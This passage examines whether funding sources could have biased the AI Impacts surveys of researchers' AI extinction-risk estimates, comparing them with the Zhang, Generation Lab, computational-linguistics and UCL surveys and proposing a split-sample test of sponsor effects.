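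Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the budget went to paying respondents, to make the sample more representative. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the funders.

That is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts slanted the survey for money, but it does less to address the concern that funders select researchers who already share their interests, which can happen without either side pressuring the other. Researchers with different priorities might have spent the same budget on detailed questions about surveillance or unemployment.

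Dietterich's objection applies to the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, which assumes that HLMI will be built. A researcher who doubts that it ever will be might put the overall risk much lower. But the three direct questions on extinction did not include that assumption, and their median answers were 5 or 10 percent. The survey also asked about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality, and AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered those questions before they saw any mention of extinction.

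Mitchell's point is harder to dismiss because all six venues publish mainly technical research. Adding four of them in 2023 barely changed the results, but that is not evidence of how specialists in AI ethics would answer. They might give lower extinction estimates and show more concern about discrimination or privacy.

### Surveys by other teams

Open Philanthropy also funded the economic study by Karger and colleagues. That study did not collect estimates of catastrophe risk, so it cannot show whether AI Impacts would have found less fear of extinction with a different sponsor.

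The best test would be an independently funded survey that asked the same kind of researchers the same question as the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues describe one that comes close, a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors. It used the same five outcomes for high-level machine intelligence. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

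The median was 2 percent in Zhang's survey and 5 percent in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which could mean that a different team gets lower estimates. But Zhang and her colleague Allan Dafoe worked on both surveys, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of sponsorship. It may also reflect only a small shift in opinion.

Other surveys used different questions. In 2023, the polling organisation Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72 percent were optimistic and 17 percent pessimistic. AI Impacts similarly found that 68 percent of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who gives such an event a 5 percent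 chance might or might not call it "plausible", so this result doesn't clearly contradict the AI Impacts median.

The UCL survey, in which few people named existential risk as their main worry, had a larger sample than the AI Impacts survey but a weaker method. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4 percent and says the UCL team did not report any effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a 4 percent response rate does leave more room for selection than the 15 percent in its own survey.

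These comparisons don't show that the sponsor changed the answers, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. Two teams with different funders could settle much of this by sending identical questions, each under its own name, to randomly chosen halves of the same list of authors. Any large difference in the answers would then have to come from the sponsor's effect on who replied or what they said. The 2022 test of logos was a rough version of this experiment, but AI Impacts reports only how many people replied to each invitation, not whether their views differed by logo.
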